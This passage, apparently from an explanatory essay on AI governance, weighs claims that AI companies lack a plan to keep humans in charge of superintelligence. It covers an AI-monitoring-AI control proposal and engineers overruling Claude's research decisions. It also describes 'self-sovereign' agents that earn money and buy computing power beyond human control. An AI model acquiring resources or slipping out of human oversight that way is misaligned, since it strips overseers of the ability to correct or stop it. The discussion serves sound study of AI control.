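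He argues that if companies build systems far more capable than people, those who rely on the systems will outcompete those who don't. He concludes that any arrangement that keeps people in charge will be unstable unless something stops the competition. The only option he knows of that is better than handing control to the systems is not to build superintelligence.

Mowshowitz takes seriously one attempt at a plan, a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to use well-behaved AI systems to monitor others and keep any dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. He calls Barak's post excellent, but points out that the scheme needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

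Mowshowitz's diagnosis fits the evidence better than the claim that Anthropic has a secret plan. Ball's lecture and the employee Teslo met both describe people who expect a handover without wanting it, and a company full of such people could drift into one. The company might also lose control without giving it away. Ball had earlier described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Still, "no plan" is too strong if it means companies are doing nothing. Testing models, monitoring them and delaying releases all help people stay in control for now, even if none would be enough for a superintelligence.

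### Evidence that could settle the disputes

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Were the networks of 2022 slightly conscious? | A definition, and a fact that nobody can measure | A widely accepted theory of consciousness that applies to machines |
| Is human intelligence general? | A definition | Nothing except agreement about the word |
| Can language models lead to human-level AI? | A forecast | Tests of whether systems built on them learn new jobs as quickly as people |
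| Was GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Mostly a definition | Under OpenAI's charter, a comparison with people across most kinds of paid work |
| Does Anthropic intend to hand power to AI? | A company's intentions | Internal plans, and records of which decisions people can still reverse |

The forecast about language models is the easiest to test, provided the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a language model. Researchers could start with Hassabis's list of missing abilities, for example by teaching a system a new job over several weeks and checking whether it improves with experience and remembers what it learned. The recent results in mathematics are less useful as a test. According to Zvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in the subject. But Hassabis said at Davos that AI would have to come up with its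 own breakthrough conjectures, and Bernhard Riemann proposed this one in 1859.

An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would show how common the view Mills reported is, but not whether the company acts on it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would be more useful if they included how often people overrule the systems and what happens when they do. If Anthropic's engineers rejected one in ten of Claude's research decisions and the company accepted the delays, the engineers would clearly still have some control. An approval rate of 100% would be harder to interpret, because Claude might be right every time or the engineers might have stopped checking.

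Mowshowitz's claim is the simplest to refute, because a company could do so by publishing a workable plan. In *AI #195*, a week before the Axios report, he asked any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it.
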